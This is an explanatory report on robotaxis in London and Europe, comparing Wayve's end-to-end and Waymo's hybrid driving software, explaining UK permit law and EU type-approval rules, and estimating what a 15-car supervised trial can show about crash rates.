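Waymo trains the parts of its driving software together, as Wayve does, but it keeps a readable layer in the middle that explicitly lists objects, their properties and the road layout alongside the unlabelled numbers. In the car, separate software checks each path the learned model proposes. Waymo also trains by reinforcement learning in simulation. In February 2026 it introduced its own world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). The model generates both video and lidar data, for scenes as rare as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

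Waymo has tried a purely end-to-end approach in research. In *EMMA* (2024), it adapted Gemini to plan a path directly from camera images and write it out as text. The model matched or beat other systems on several benchmarks. Waymo's taxis still use the mixed design, which the company considers better than a purely end-to-end or purely modular one.

Waymo has also measured how much learned driving improves with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) drew on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They trained 84 models of different sizes, with different amounts of computing power, to predict eleven seconds of traffic from the preceding five. For a given amount of computing power C, the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computing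 power, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times larger and be trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

Prediction errors fell along a power law as computing power rose. A model can predict recorded trips well and still drive badly once its own small errors change what happens next, so the researchers also let the models drive in 30-second simulations. They counted a failure when the simulated car caused a collision, or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Training with more computing power reduced these failures too.

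One of their findings helps Wayve's case. The improvement began to level off, and the researchers listed the form of the input as one of several possible reasons. Their models received only a list of road lines, traffic lights and the position, size and speed of each road user, without camera images. The researchers suspected that information lost in making that list could be holding the models back, and Kendall founded Wayve on much the same suspicion.

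Kendall accepts that the old contrast has weakened. He told Sequoia Capital that dividing the industry so simply may be unfair because every serious developer now uses deep learning, though he thinks the incumbents still rely heavily on maps, hardware and hand-built connections between components.

### A cyclist at the roadworks

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a narrow London street where a water company dug up one side this morning, and the roadworks aren't on any map yet. Parked cars line the other side, and the cones leave room for only one vehicle. A cyclist ahead pulls out to get round the cones while a van approaches from the other end. A good driver would slow down early, stay behind the cyclist and watch how the van moves to judge who should go first.

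A Wayve car has no map for the cones to contradict, so its software treats them as part of the street. The cameras record the cones, the cyclist and the van, and the radar adds distance and speed. If the training data contained enough similar scenes, the network will produce a path that stays behind the cyclist and then follows through the gap. Dickmann saw something similar in Leonberg, on a tight left turn between parked vehicles. The car slowed well in advance for an oncoming delivery van, kept to the right and got round without forcing the van to brake hard.

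If glare from low sun hides the cyclist from the front cameras, a system without lidar has to rely on radar alone, and Dickmann thought the radar on the test car looked sparse. In an odd road layout, the network might also treat an unfamiliar barrier as something the car can squeeze past, and no written rule would prevent that.

A Waymo car's map shows a clear lane where the hole now is. The lidar measures the cones and the remaining gap, the software detects the mismatch, and other Waymo cars receive the update. The learned model tracks the cyclist as a distinct object, predicts the swerve and proposes a path, which the checking software approves or rejects. If a worker starts directing traffic by hand, the car can request help from a person. Saskia Koopman reported in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that Waymo's cars can check with a remote operator whether someone waving them through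 a red light has the authority to do so.

This design can be over-cautious in more ways. The checking software might reject every path through a gap that a London taxi driver would readily take, and the car would then sit in front of the van until a remote operator answered. It can also get roadworks wrong, as Waymo's cars did in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway works in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, changed it to recognise construction zones better and slow down when one seems likely, and gave remote staff more ability to help.

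Those incidents happened on American motorways, where speeds are higher and there are no cyclists. But they show that a car with lidar, maps and a checking layer can still fail to respect a row of cones. Wayve has no comparable list of incidents, partly because a safety operator would normally have taken over before a similar mistake became one.

### Can Wayve enter a city without mapping it?

Much of the commercial case for the June memorandum depends on Wayve's claim that it can. Stellantis expects this ability to make expansion faster and cheaper.

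The main evidence is the AI-500 Roadshow, a 2025 tour in which Wayve took one model to cities in Europe, North America and Asia, with no retraining between cities and no region-specific code. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities, which took 90 days and more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. The test fleet had never used the AI Driver in 62% of the cities. For 47%, Wayve had only sparse data from carmakers or other fleets, and for 14%, about 13 cities, it had none.

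By the end of the year the tour had passed 500 cities, 219 of them with no prior local data, according to Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*. Wayve calls the driving in all of these cities "zero-shot", meaning that nobody adjusted the model for the city, though the training data included some from more than half of them.

Wayve's cars did drive on ordinary roads in hundreds of places without detailed maps. It is harder to tell how well they drove, because Wayve's written account doesn't include the number of interventions by safety drivers. A city counts towards the total no matter how often the safety driver took over. The cars also spent an average of only about 110 hours in each of the first 90 cities.

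Local experience still makes a large difference. When Wayve began driving in Japan, its cars managed their first trips on day one, but a month of local data then doubled their performance on the company's internal measure, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025). ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve adapted the model to the United States with 500 hours of local driving over eight weeks. This local preparation was quick and probably took much less work than mapping every street.

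London can't settle the matter, because Wayve began testing there in 2019, seven years before its first public rides. Kaity Fischer's claim in City AM's *Wayve* that the company does not "operate within a geofence" also needs qualifying, since passengers at launch could go anywhere in London except the airports. That is an unusually large area, which a supervised service can cover because a person is there to handle whatever the software cannot. A Level 4 car has an operating area by definition, and Wayve will have to show that its software can drive unsupervised throughout the area it chooses. Waymo plans to start with a few cars in a small part of London, then expand.

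Outsiders have seen only short demonstrations. Dickmann's drive covered a motorway, country roads and old town centres, and turned his scepticism into "cautious optimism", but the morning was dry, without low sun, and he classed the system as supervised Level 2+. *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a three-mile loop in north London with no problems apart from one firm stop at a changing traffic light. Wayve arranged both drives, and a system could do equally well on a hundred such drives and still be far too dangerous to use without supervision.

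Serious crashes are so rare that a car must drive a huge distance before anyone can tell whether it avoids them. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the first 10,000 hours of the roadshow would come to 200,000 miles. Waymo's cars were covering more than four million driverless miles a week by June 2026, with far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers by the company's own count. Those miles were in 11 American cities, most of which have wider and straighter streets than London, so they don't show how well Waymo will do in Europe. But Wayve has no comparable driverless record yet, and visiting more cities with a safety driver on board won't provide one.

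### Can anyone inspect the network?

Before a car carries passengers without a driver, its developer has to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Separate modules make this easier. Engineers can require the object detector to find a pedestrian at 50 metres and test that requirement on its own, and after a crash they can look for the module that failed. A single network has fewer parts to inspect, and retraining it to correct one fault may change how it behaves in other situations.

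Nissan's Eiichi Akashi had this difficulty with Wayve's system. Dickmann expects it to be the hardest problem for end-to-end systems in Europe, because approval there requires developers to explain how a system behaves. Waymo told Shirouzu that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

Kendall answers that the objection was reasonable five or ten years ago, but that engineers now have good tools for understanding these networks. He also thinks it is naive to expect to trace the behaviour of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. He believes that adding rules to a learned system often combines the drawbacks of both approaches, or just adds cost and complexity.

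He has a point about tracing. In the recall report, Waymo attributed the cars' behaviour to wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Different cars may have failed for different reasons, but having a readable middle layer evidently did not lead Waymo to a single public explanation.

Wayve's LINGO model can describe the car's driving in words and answer questions about it. This may reassure a passenger, but a plausible explanation is not necessarily the real cause of a decision. Probing is a more rigorous method, in which researchers train a small classifier to read one fact from a network's internal numbers, such as whether a cyclist is about to turn. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used it to link errors in a network's internal predictions to its planning. Work like this can help engineers find faults, but it is a long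 way from certifying that no serious ones remain.

In dismissing hybrids, Kendall also overlooks their best feature, which is that a separate check can be useful even if nobody understands the network. The checking software needs only the planned path and a cyclist's position to reject a path that would hit the cyclist. It will fail if the sensors miss the cyclist, so Waymo's lidar and checking layer are more useful together than separately. Waymo's driverless miles are good evidence for the whole combination, but they can't show whether the maps, the lidar or the checks contribute most, or whether Wayve could leave one of them out.

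Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop and deploy, but told Shirouzu that he wouldn't call either technology safer. His university has worked with Wayve on certification. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announced a joint method for testing the datasets behind self-driving software. A Warwick professor presented the method to the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules. With a standard test of this kind, a regulator could ask whether Wayve's data contain enough cyclists on wet streets at dusk, but would still need other evidence of how the network responds to them.

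## Why does Wayve's London taxi still have a driver?

Wayve and Uber run their London service under private hire licensing, which in Britain requires a licensed driver. Since late May 2026, companies have been able to apply for an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit, which can allow them to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Wright (2026) reported in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of the companies planning robotaxis in London had applied by mid-October.

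Wayve's London taxi has a driver because Wayve and Uber chose the licence that requires one. The alternative starts with a government test of whether the car can drive itself safely, which nobody in London had passed when the service opened. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) is therefore half right in calling the reason "legal rather than technical".

### The service that opened on 3 September

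Customers who request an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may get one of Wayve's Ford Mustang Mach-Es at no extra cost. According to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026), the app shows the fare in advance, and customers can switch to an ordinary car until the Wayve one arrives. Wayve wrote at the launch that passengers unlock the doors with their phones and start the trip either there or on a screen in the car that works in 64 languages.

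Few Londoners are likely to get a Wayve car. In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) counted 12 at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Uber and Wayve held a launch party near Westminster, and the first invitations promised "autonomous rides in the city for the first time".

TfL licensed Wayve's London taxis on condition that "a trained and TfL licensed private hire driver" is on board to oversee the trip and take over if needed, Highways Magazine reported in August. Olivia Solon, who rode in one for Bloomberg on a wet morning in the first week, described the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel.

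TfL's approval covers up to 15 cars for one year, Caroline Russell said on 5 August in the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Russell chairs the transport committee of the Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. The rides still had licensed drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Wayve and Uber do not appear to have published figures for rides, collisions or driver interventions since the launch.

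### In law, a person is driving

Under private hire rules, the person in the driver's seat of a Wayve car has to stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. If the car runs a red light, that person has committed the offence, even if the software was steering.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the main British law on self-driving, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The driver in a Wayve car is there to monitor and intervene, so the "autonomous rides" of the launch publicity were not autonomous in the Act's sense. Russell made much the same point in August, noting that the cars would start without "actually operating in fully autonomous mode".

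Private hire licensing doesn't allow a car to operate without a driver, however well the car performs. It covers the driver, the vehicle and the booking company, and software can't hold a driver's licence. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, told the Assembly's transport committee that no autonomous vehicle could currently meet the private hire requirements, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. Wayve and Uber will have to start again under the other law to remove the driver.

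They could have used that law from the start, because an APS permit can also cover trials with a safety operator. The private hire route was probably quicker, since Uber already had a licensed private hire business in London and TfL could approve the cars without waiting for two national agencies.

### How a company gets permission to remove the driver

Part 5 of the 2024 Act provides for the permits, and the regulations in Statutory Instrument 2026/439 fill in the details. Both came into force on 15 May 2026. The government made the regulations under the negative procedure, which doesn't require a vote in Parliament. A House of Lords committee drew them to the House's special attention, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026).

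A company that wants to run driverless taxis in London needs approval from two national agencies and from TfL, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities.

The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which also approves new car designs, first decides whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. If it can, the car goes on an official list created by the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords in February that cars for a commercial APS fleet must be shown to drive themselves safely "at all times", according to Parallel Parliament's *Taxis* (2026).

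"At all times" must mean within an operating area, because a listing can be limited to certain streets or a town, or exclude snow. Wayve could more easily gather convincing evidence about a few boroughs than about the whole area its supervised cars cover. Wayve also keeps retraining its network, so the agency would have to decide how much of the evidence about one version still applies to the next.

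The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles permits on behalf of the transport secretary. It assesses the service rather than the driving, and its review includes how the company will protect passengers and serve older and disabled people. It consults the police, other emergency services and road authorities, and it can attach conditions. A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

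The DVSA needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL, before it can grant a permit for a service that resembles a taxi or minicab. TfL has six weeks to consent or refuse, and it must give written reasons for a refusal. If it misses the deadline or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

If TfL refuses consent and gives proper reasons, the application ends, and the company has no specific right of appeal under the legislation. TfL can't approve part of a proposal or rewrite it during the six weeks, so the two sides have to negotiate any changes to the streets, hours or number of cars beforehand, in informal talks with no deadline.

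If TfL consents, the DVSA makes the final decision and then monitors the service. Passengers are not responsible for how the car behaves. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable. For the red light in Camden, the authorities could send a penalty notice to the car's registered keeper, probably Uber in Wayve's case. The DVSA could also restrict or suspend the service after a crash or repeated offences.

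This is a pilot arrangement, and the government plans to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. A company will then have to take legal responsibility for the driving system, and an operator, which can be the same company, will have to deal with problems during any trip with nobody in the driver's seat.

| | Private hire licence | APS permit for driverless rides, pilot phase | Full regime, planned for late 2027 |
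|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Licensed driver | May be empty | May be empty |
| Who decides that the car can drive itself | No decision needed | Vehicle Certification Agency, by listing | Authorisation under the 2024 Act |
| Who licenses the service | TfL | DVSA, with TfL's consent | DVSA, with TfL's consent |
| Who is responsible for safe driving | The driver | The permit holder and its partners | The developer or carmaker, with an operator for day-to-day problems |

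### How safe must a driverless taxi be?

The 2018 Act sets only a loose standard for the pilot. A listed vehicle must be capable, "in at least some circumstances or situations", of safely driving itself. The Act leaves it to the government, and in practice to the VCA, to decide what counts as safe.

The 2024 Act is more demanding. It requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with those vehicles than without them.

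"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than "average". The average crash rate includes people who were drunk, texting or half asleep, so a robotaxi could crash less often than average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The second aim concerns the roads as a whole. Robotaxis that drove as well as a good bus driver might meet the first aim but not the second if they drew passengers off buses and put thousands more cars on the street.

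Neither aim is expressed as a number. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the government is consulting from June until September on a draft of the statement, which will guide both vehicle authorisation and a yearly evaluation of fleet performance. A company that sought a listing in 2026 therefore had to build its safety case before the final wording existed. Its permit might also outlast the pilot. If it started an 18-month service in March 2027, the permit would run until September 2028, well after the planned start of the full regime.

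### Why had nobody applied?

The government had promised robotaxis in London by the spring of 2026. In a June 2025 Department for Transport release, Wayve welcomed the decision to bring the pilots forward to 2026 and said it could now prioritise the UK for early deployment. A year later, in July, the trade body techUK (2026) still said that self-driving passenger services would arrive in London that year, subject to TfL's approval of pilot applications "now under consideration".

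Wright reported in October that none of the companies had formally applied, so techUK's statement is puzzling. The trade body may have meant informal talks, or the private hire approval that TfL gave Wayve and Uber shortly afterwards.

Unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL was to blame because it had not produced guidelines for the companies to follow. Kersley spent two weeks talking to TfL insiders, companies and researchers and found a more complicated explanation, which included infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party.

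TfL's missing guidance can explain only part of the delay. The first step, the vehicle listing, doesn't involve TfL, and in early September no operator in London had completed it. TfL also can't block an application by failing to respond, because its silence would count as consent.

The guidance still matters because a company can spend months preparing and TfL can still refuse, as long as it gives reasons. A company therefore has good reason to wait until it knows what TfL will accept. In October, TfL had promised guidance but set no date for it, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

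Permission would not bring paid driverless rides immediately either. FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026) gives early 2028 as the most plausible time for Waymo to start them in London, partly because Waymo usually spends months on free or employee-only rides first. Wayve has never run a driverless public service, so it would have reason to be at least as cautious.

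### What London's politicians object to

The committee's report came out on 12 October under the headline "DfT v TfL" (London Assembly, 2026). DfT is the Department for Transport. The committee had set out to decide what TfL should consider before giving consent, and it concluded that it had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome these services. It has no vote on any permit, but TfL has the committee's recommendations as it drafts its guidance.

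The committee's main doubt was about safety. The companies base their safety claims on studies in American cities, and the committee was not convinced that the results would apply in London. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the claims themselves when he spoke to the committee. Witnesses described cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and dealing awkwardly with emergency services.

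Other objections concern accessibility and passenger safety. The cars on trial in London can't take a wheelchair, and without a driver nobody would be there to help an older or disabled passenger get in. The committee heard no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted, coerced or taken ill during a ride. A driver can see that someone has collapsed and head for a hospital, but in a driverless taxi the car or a remote worker would have to detect the problem first.

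Under the government's guidance, local authorities need not assess whether the car can drive safely, because the two national agencies do that. But the Act sets no criteria for consent and gives TfL wide discretion, so refusing on safety grounds would not obviously be improper. A refusal would be easier to defend if TfL based it on the matters suggested in the guidance, such as fit with the mayor's transport strategy, pick-up points, support for local accessibility and what the cars do between passengers.

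### Can London limit the number of robotaxis?

TfL has had the power to refuse consent since May. Christine Calderato, its strategy director, told the committee that TfL can't attach conditions to a permit it doesn't issue, and that it has "no further ongoing role" once the cars are on the street. Sadiq Khan, the mayor, overstated these limits in June when he told the Assembly that "we have no regulatory powers over these automated vehicles", as TaxiPoint reported.

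If a permit holder wants to add vehicles, the DVSA has to ask TfL for consent again. If a company with a permit for 20 cars later wanted 200, TfL could refuse and keep the fleet at 20. But TfL can't reduce a fleet it has already accepted. The DVSA can, and it must listen to TfL first but doesn't need its agreement. TfL also has to judge each request separately, which makes it hard to set a limit for the whole city.

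The *Guardian* reported on 1 November that Khan was lobbying for more powers over automated vehicles and had raised the possibility of a cap, citing congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and minicab drivers. According to EconoTimes, the newspaper gave no figure for the cap and no timetable. The committee had already recommended that TfL issue and withdraw the permits itself, and set fleet limits, once the full regime begins.

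The request follows one from 2018, when Khan asked the government for the right to cap Uber and similar services, as Fleishman (2018) reported in *London Mayor Calls on U.K. Government for Right to Cap Uber*. According to TaxiPoint, TfL and the trade have repeatedly asked for such powers over private hire numbers, but governments have preferred to leave supply to the market. The trade paper asked whether the limit of 15 Wayve cars was the first time TfL had managed to cap a private hire fleet.

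TfL said on 28 September that it had cleared modifications to as many as 15 cars for trials. This probably wasn't much of a precedent. Uber can still add ordinary minicabs, and the 15-car limit wouldn't apply to a driverless service, which would run under different legislation.

The Department for Transport (2026) defended national permits in a letter to the committee in July. It cited the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review British law, which had found that the old licensing categories fit driverless cars poorly. For example, a car club lends people a car, and a minicab firm takes them somewhere. If a car can drive itself to the customer's destination, it is hard to tell which service the company is providing. The department also wanted consistent safety standards across Great Britain and pointed out that local authorities still influence what happens in their areas.

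This is a strong argument for a national safety test. If TfL, Leeds and Bristol each had to judge Wayve's software, they would all need specialists whom even national agencies struggle to hire, and they might reach different conclusions. It is a much weaker argument against letting cities limit the number of robotaxis. TfL knows better than the DVSA how many empty cars should circle Soho on a Friday night, and the answer has little to do with what suits Leeds. Parliament could keep the safety test national and let London cap the number of robotaxis on its streets.

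The economic case is more about speed than about who signs the permit. Simon Lightwood, another transport minister, told Parliament in April that the scheme would support growth through safe deployment, with independent assessment and enforcement (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Lightwood, 2026). The department projects thousands of jobs and billions of pounds for the economy by 2035. BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers, asked for a "clear, proportionate and predictable route to market". The present route is hardly predictable while TfL's guidance is missing, so the business lobby and the committee both have reason to want it published. Wayve argues that early pilots will build public trust. They may, but a poll for the committee found that more Londoners oppose robotaxis than support them.

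By October the politics had shifted in London's favour. Wright thought Andy Burnham's government was uneasy about the pace Keir Starmer's had set, and that Burnham's support for devolution might make him receptive to the committee's case. On 3 December the Assembly went further and asked the mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

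### What can 15 cars prove in a year?

If American evidence doesn't persuade London, Wayve's trial could provide some from the city itself, but its fleet of 15 may be too small to drive enough miles to assess safety. The London Assembly noted before one of the committee's hearings that sceptics think autonomous vehicles have not driven enough miles anywhere for such an assessment.

Assume that each car drives 100 miles a day, every day of the year. The fleet would cover

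15 × 100 × 365 = 547,500 miles.

Now assume the best possible result, a year without a single serious crash. The true crash rate could still be well above zero, because a small fleet can be lucky. Statisticians usually treat rare, independent events like these as a Poisson process. If the true rate is r serious crashes per million miles, the chance of seeing none in 0.5475 million miles is e^(−0.5475r). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

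r = −ln(0.05) / 0.5475 ≈ 3.0 / 0.5475 ≈ 5.5 serious crashes per million miles.

A 15-car fleet that averaged 5.5 serious crashes per million miles would still have a one-in-twenty chance of going a year without one. Someone who drives 7,000 miles a year at that rate would have a serious crash about every 26 years. Few people would call that driver careful and competent, yet a year without a serious crash would only just rule out that rate for the fleet.

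Running the trial for longer would lower the upper bound on the serious crash rate only slowly. To bring it down to one crash per ten million miles, Wayve's 15 cars would have to drive 30 million miles without a serious crash, which would take about 55 years. Waymo's American fleet drives more than four million driverless miles a week, so it covers that distance in under eight weeks.

One serious crash in the year would be just as hard to interpret. The same method would give a range of about 0.09 to 8.7 serious crashes per million miles, which could describe either an excellent driver or a dangerous one. Investigators might learn a lot from the crash's cause, but nobody could calculate a useful crash rate from it.

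The 547,500 miles are also counted in the calculation as a single test, but they would probably be split among several versions of the software, because Wayve keeps improving it. The newest version, the one that would matter for a permit, might have driven only a few weeks' worth of those miles.

### Why supervised miles prove even less

All these figures describe the software and the human driver together. Suppose the software alone would cause 20 serious crashes per million miles, and the driver prevents 19 of them. The service would record one per million miles and passengers would be fairly well protected, but without the driver the rate would be 20 times higher.

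The better the safety driver, the less we can learn about the software from a clean record. If the driver catches 95% of the software's dangerous mistakes, a year without a serious crash would put the upper bound for the software alone at 110 serious crashes per million miles, not 5.5. If the driver catches 99%, the bound would be 550. The true percentage is unknown, so nobody can correct for it.

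Engineers can learn more from the moments when the driver takes over by rebuilding the scene in a simulator and letting the software continue, to see whether it would have braked for a cyclist, for example. This is probably the most valuable safety evidence the London service will produce, though its reliability depends on how accurate the simulator is. Raw counts of takeovers are a poor substitute because a nervous driver may take over several times an hour unnecessarily, and a bored one may fail to step in when needed.

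A taxi with a licensed driver on board won't have to do everything a driverless taxi does. The driver can ask for directions when a police officer waves the car out of a closed road, or wake a drunk passenger who has fallen asleep. A year of trips like these would provide little evidence of whether a remote worker could handle either situation.

London can learn more from the trial about traffic than about serious crashes, because small delays are far more common. If a Wayve car held up a bus once every 500 miles, the fleet would do so about 1,100 times in a year, enough to compare streets, times of day and versions of the software. But if the driver takes the wheel after five seconds, the length of the delay doesn't show how long the car would have sat there by itself. TfL would therefore need the log of takeovers as well as the delays, and the committee has asked TfL to require clear data-sharing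 plans from driverless services.

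## What must a driverless taxi clear in the European Union?

Before a driverless taxi can operate in the EU, one authority has to approve the car and its driving system, another has to allow it to drive itself on particular streets, and a third has to license the company to carry paying passengers. The EU makes the rules for approving vehicles. Member states decide where driverless cars may operate and who may run a taxi service, though many leave taxi licences to cities or districts.

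News reports often call any one of these permissions "approval", which can make a company look closer to opening a service than it is. A carmaker could hold EU approval for a van that still isn't allowed to drive itself on any street in Munich. A taxi firm there could have a licence to carry passengers but no car that can legally operate without a driver.

| Permission | What the authority decides | Who makes the rules | Who decides in Germany |
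|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Whether the car can drive itself safely | The EU, or a member state for its own territory | The federal motor authority |
| Operating area | Which streets the car may use without a driver | Member states | A state or federal authority, or the federal motorway company on its own roads |
| Passenger licence | Whether the company may carry people for money | Member states | Usually a local licensing office |

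### How does the EU approve a car that drives itself?

Every new car model sold in the EU needs type approval, an official certificate that the design meets the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a maker applies to one national authority and the other member states accept the result. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the EU's general law on vehicle safety, provided the legal basis for approving automated vehicles. The European Commission then added the technical requirements for fully automated driving in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

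Germany's federal motor authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), lists its preconditions in *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. Before the KBA examines the car, the maker needs a certificate for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find hazards, check design changes and deal with faults. A few weeks of tests can cover only a tiny part of what a taxi will meet in its working life, so the KBA has to rely on those procedures for the rest.

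The maker then submits a description of the vehicle and its driving function, along with a safety case. For a taxi, the maker might have to explain how the car would clear a junction if a camera failed halfway across, and give evidence that it can. The authority, or a testing firm working for it, checks the safety case and tests the car in a range of traffic scenarios. Makers may use simulations for part of the evidence if they can show that the simulator is realistic enough.

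The Commission's newer rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, show how specific the tests can be. Testers use an object that stands for the smallest person the car is meant to detect. They put it behind a bend, near the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. Each time, the car must stop, then continue once the testers remove the object. It may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anything in its path. The requirement to avoid every collision can't apply on city streets, because no car doing 50 km/h can stop for someone who steps out two metres ahead. For ordinary roads, the regulation instead sets conditions under which the car must be able to avoid a crash.

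After approval, the maker has to monitor the cars on the road and report to the authority what it finds. It also needs approval for any software change that affects what the authority approved. Wayve would have to agree with the authority on which of its network updates need approval.

The rules also cover the maker's partners. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which reworded this part in March 2026, requires the maker to ensure, through contracts or other suitable arrangements, that every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the driving system meets the relevant safety management requirements. If Stellantis applied as the maker, that would include Wayve, and probably Uber as fleet operator. Their non-binding memorandum would be unlikely to satisfy an auditor.

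### What does the limit of 1,500 count?

Many vehicle rules assume that someone is driving. For example, the EU requires new cars to warn a distracted driver, which makes no sense while a car is driving itself. In 2022 the Commission exempted fully automated vehicles from some of these rules to allow a "progressive but quick introduction of the technology", according to the act published on EUR-Lex. Makers could use the exemptions only for small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 a year.

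The annex that sets the small-series limit, *Small series and end-of-series limits* (2020), refers to units of one type of vehicle "registered, made available on the market or entered into service annually in the Union", so the limit covers one year's new cars of one type across all 27 member states. A type is roughly one maker's model and can include several variants. The limit doesn't restrict how many robotaxis one company may own or how many may be on the road at once.

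Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, compared the limit of 1,500 cars per model per year with the plans of Pony.ai and Verne, which want more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. A company that wants 2,000 cars of one model with EU approval can register 1,500 this year and the other 500 in January. Spreading the cars across several countries wouldn't help, because the countries share the limit. If the company bought 1,000 each of two models, it could register all 2,000 in the same year. It could also ask for national approval, as Pony.ai and Verne did in Croatia, but that approval is valid only in the country that grants it.

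So the limit would delay a fleet of 2,000 by a few months at most. It is a much bigger obstacle for a carmaker that hopes to make robotaxis cheap by building many of them. Over 250 working days, 1,500 vehicles is six a day, and a large car factory can build six in a quarter of an hour.

Stellantis might reach the limit sooner than most, because Uber and Bolt could both want its van. If the authority treated the versions with Wayve's and Pony.ai's software as variants of one type, Uber and Bolt would have to share 1,500 vans a year.

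Under the limit, one type could add at most 13,500 cars from 2027 through 2035 (9 years × 1,500). Reaching BCG's forecast of 120,000 robotaxis in Europe would take nine types, each selling its full allowance every year, with no cars scrapped. The EU's share of that total would be smaller if the forecast includes Britain, where the limit doesn't apply.

### Has the EU lifted the limit?

The EU has lifted the limit only for parking. When EU countries backed the limit in 2022, the plan was to review it after two years, according to Connected Automated Driving, a European information site. In a written question titled *Supporting autonomous vehicles and innovation in the EU automotive sector*, Maran (2025), a member of the European Parliament, asked when the Commission would act. Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission vice-president, answered in May 2025 that it planned to lift the limit for valet parking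 that year and for the other uses by 2026.

Makers could not sell valet parking systems in unlimited numbers until 2026, and the change needed two legal acts. The implementing regulation of 3 March set the technical requirements. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published on 2 June, then added valet parking to the list of systems exempt from the sales limit. The list still does not include robotaxis. Popa reported the limit as still in force on 11 September, and the Commission does not appear to have lifted it for robotaxis by early December.

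The Commission said parking came first because international rules on steering and braking had changed to suit cars that either a person or a computer can drive. A self-parking car could therefore meet the normal vehicle rules without the exemptions that justified the limit. Séjourné said the EU would have to adapt further technical rules for the other uses, and the Commission was also working on global rules at the United Nations.

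### How does Germany let a car drive without a driver?

Germany passed its law on Level 4 driving in 2021, before the EU had an approval procedure. In the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the federal government explained that companies could already test driverless vehicles on public roads and that it wanted regular operation to begin, at first in fixed areas.

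A company can apply to the KBA for a German operating permit for its vehicle. Since 2022 the KBA has also been able to issue EU type approval for vehicles built in small series. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, treats these as separate procedures in a 2023 paper. A German permit doesn't oblige France to admit the car.

The vehicle also needs an approved operating area. Under the German law, as parliament sent it to the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber of the German states, the authority responsible under state or federal law approves the area, or the federal motorway company does so for the roads it manages. Hamburg is both a city and a state, so one government can consider driverless vans alongside its buses, while Munich is part of Bavaria and has less control over the rules.

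Inside its approved area, the car doesn't need a driver. A technical supervisor, who can work from a control centre, takes over some of the driver's responsibilities, as the law firm Rödl explained in its *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* while the law was still a draft. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid white line, the car stops and proposes a path. The supervisor assesses the situation and approves or refuses the path, but the car does the driving. The supervisor can also switch the driving system off.

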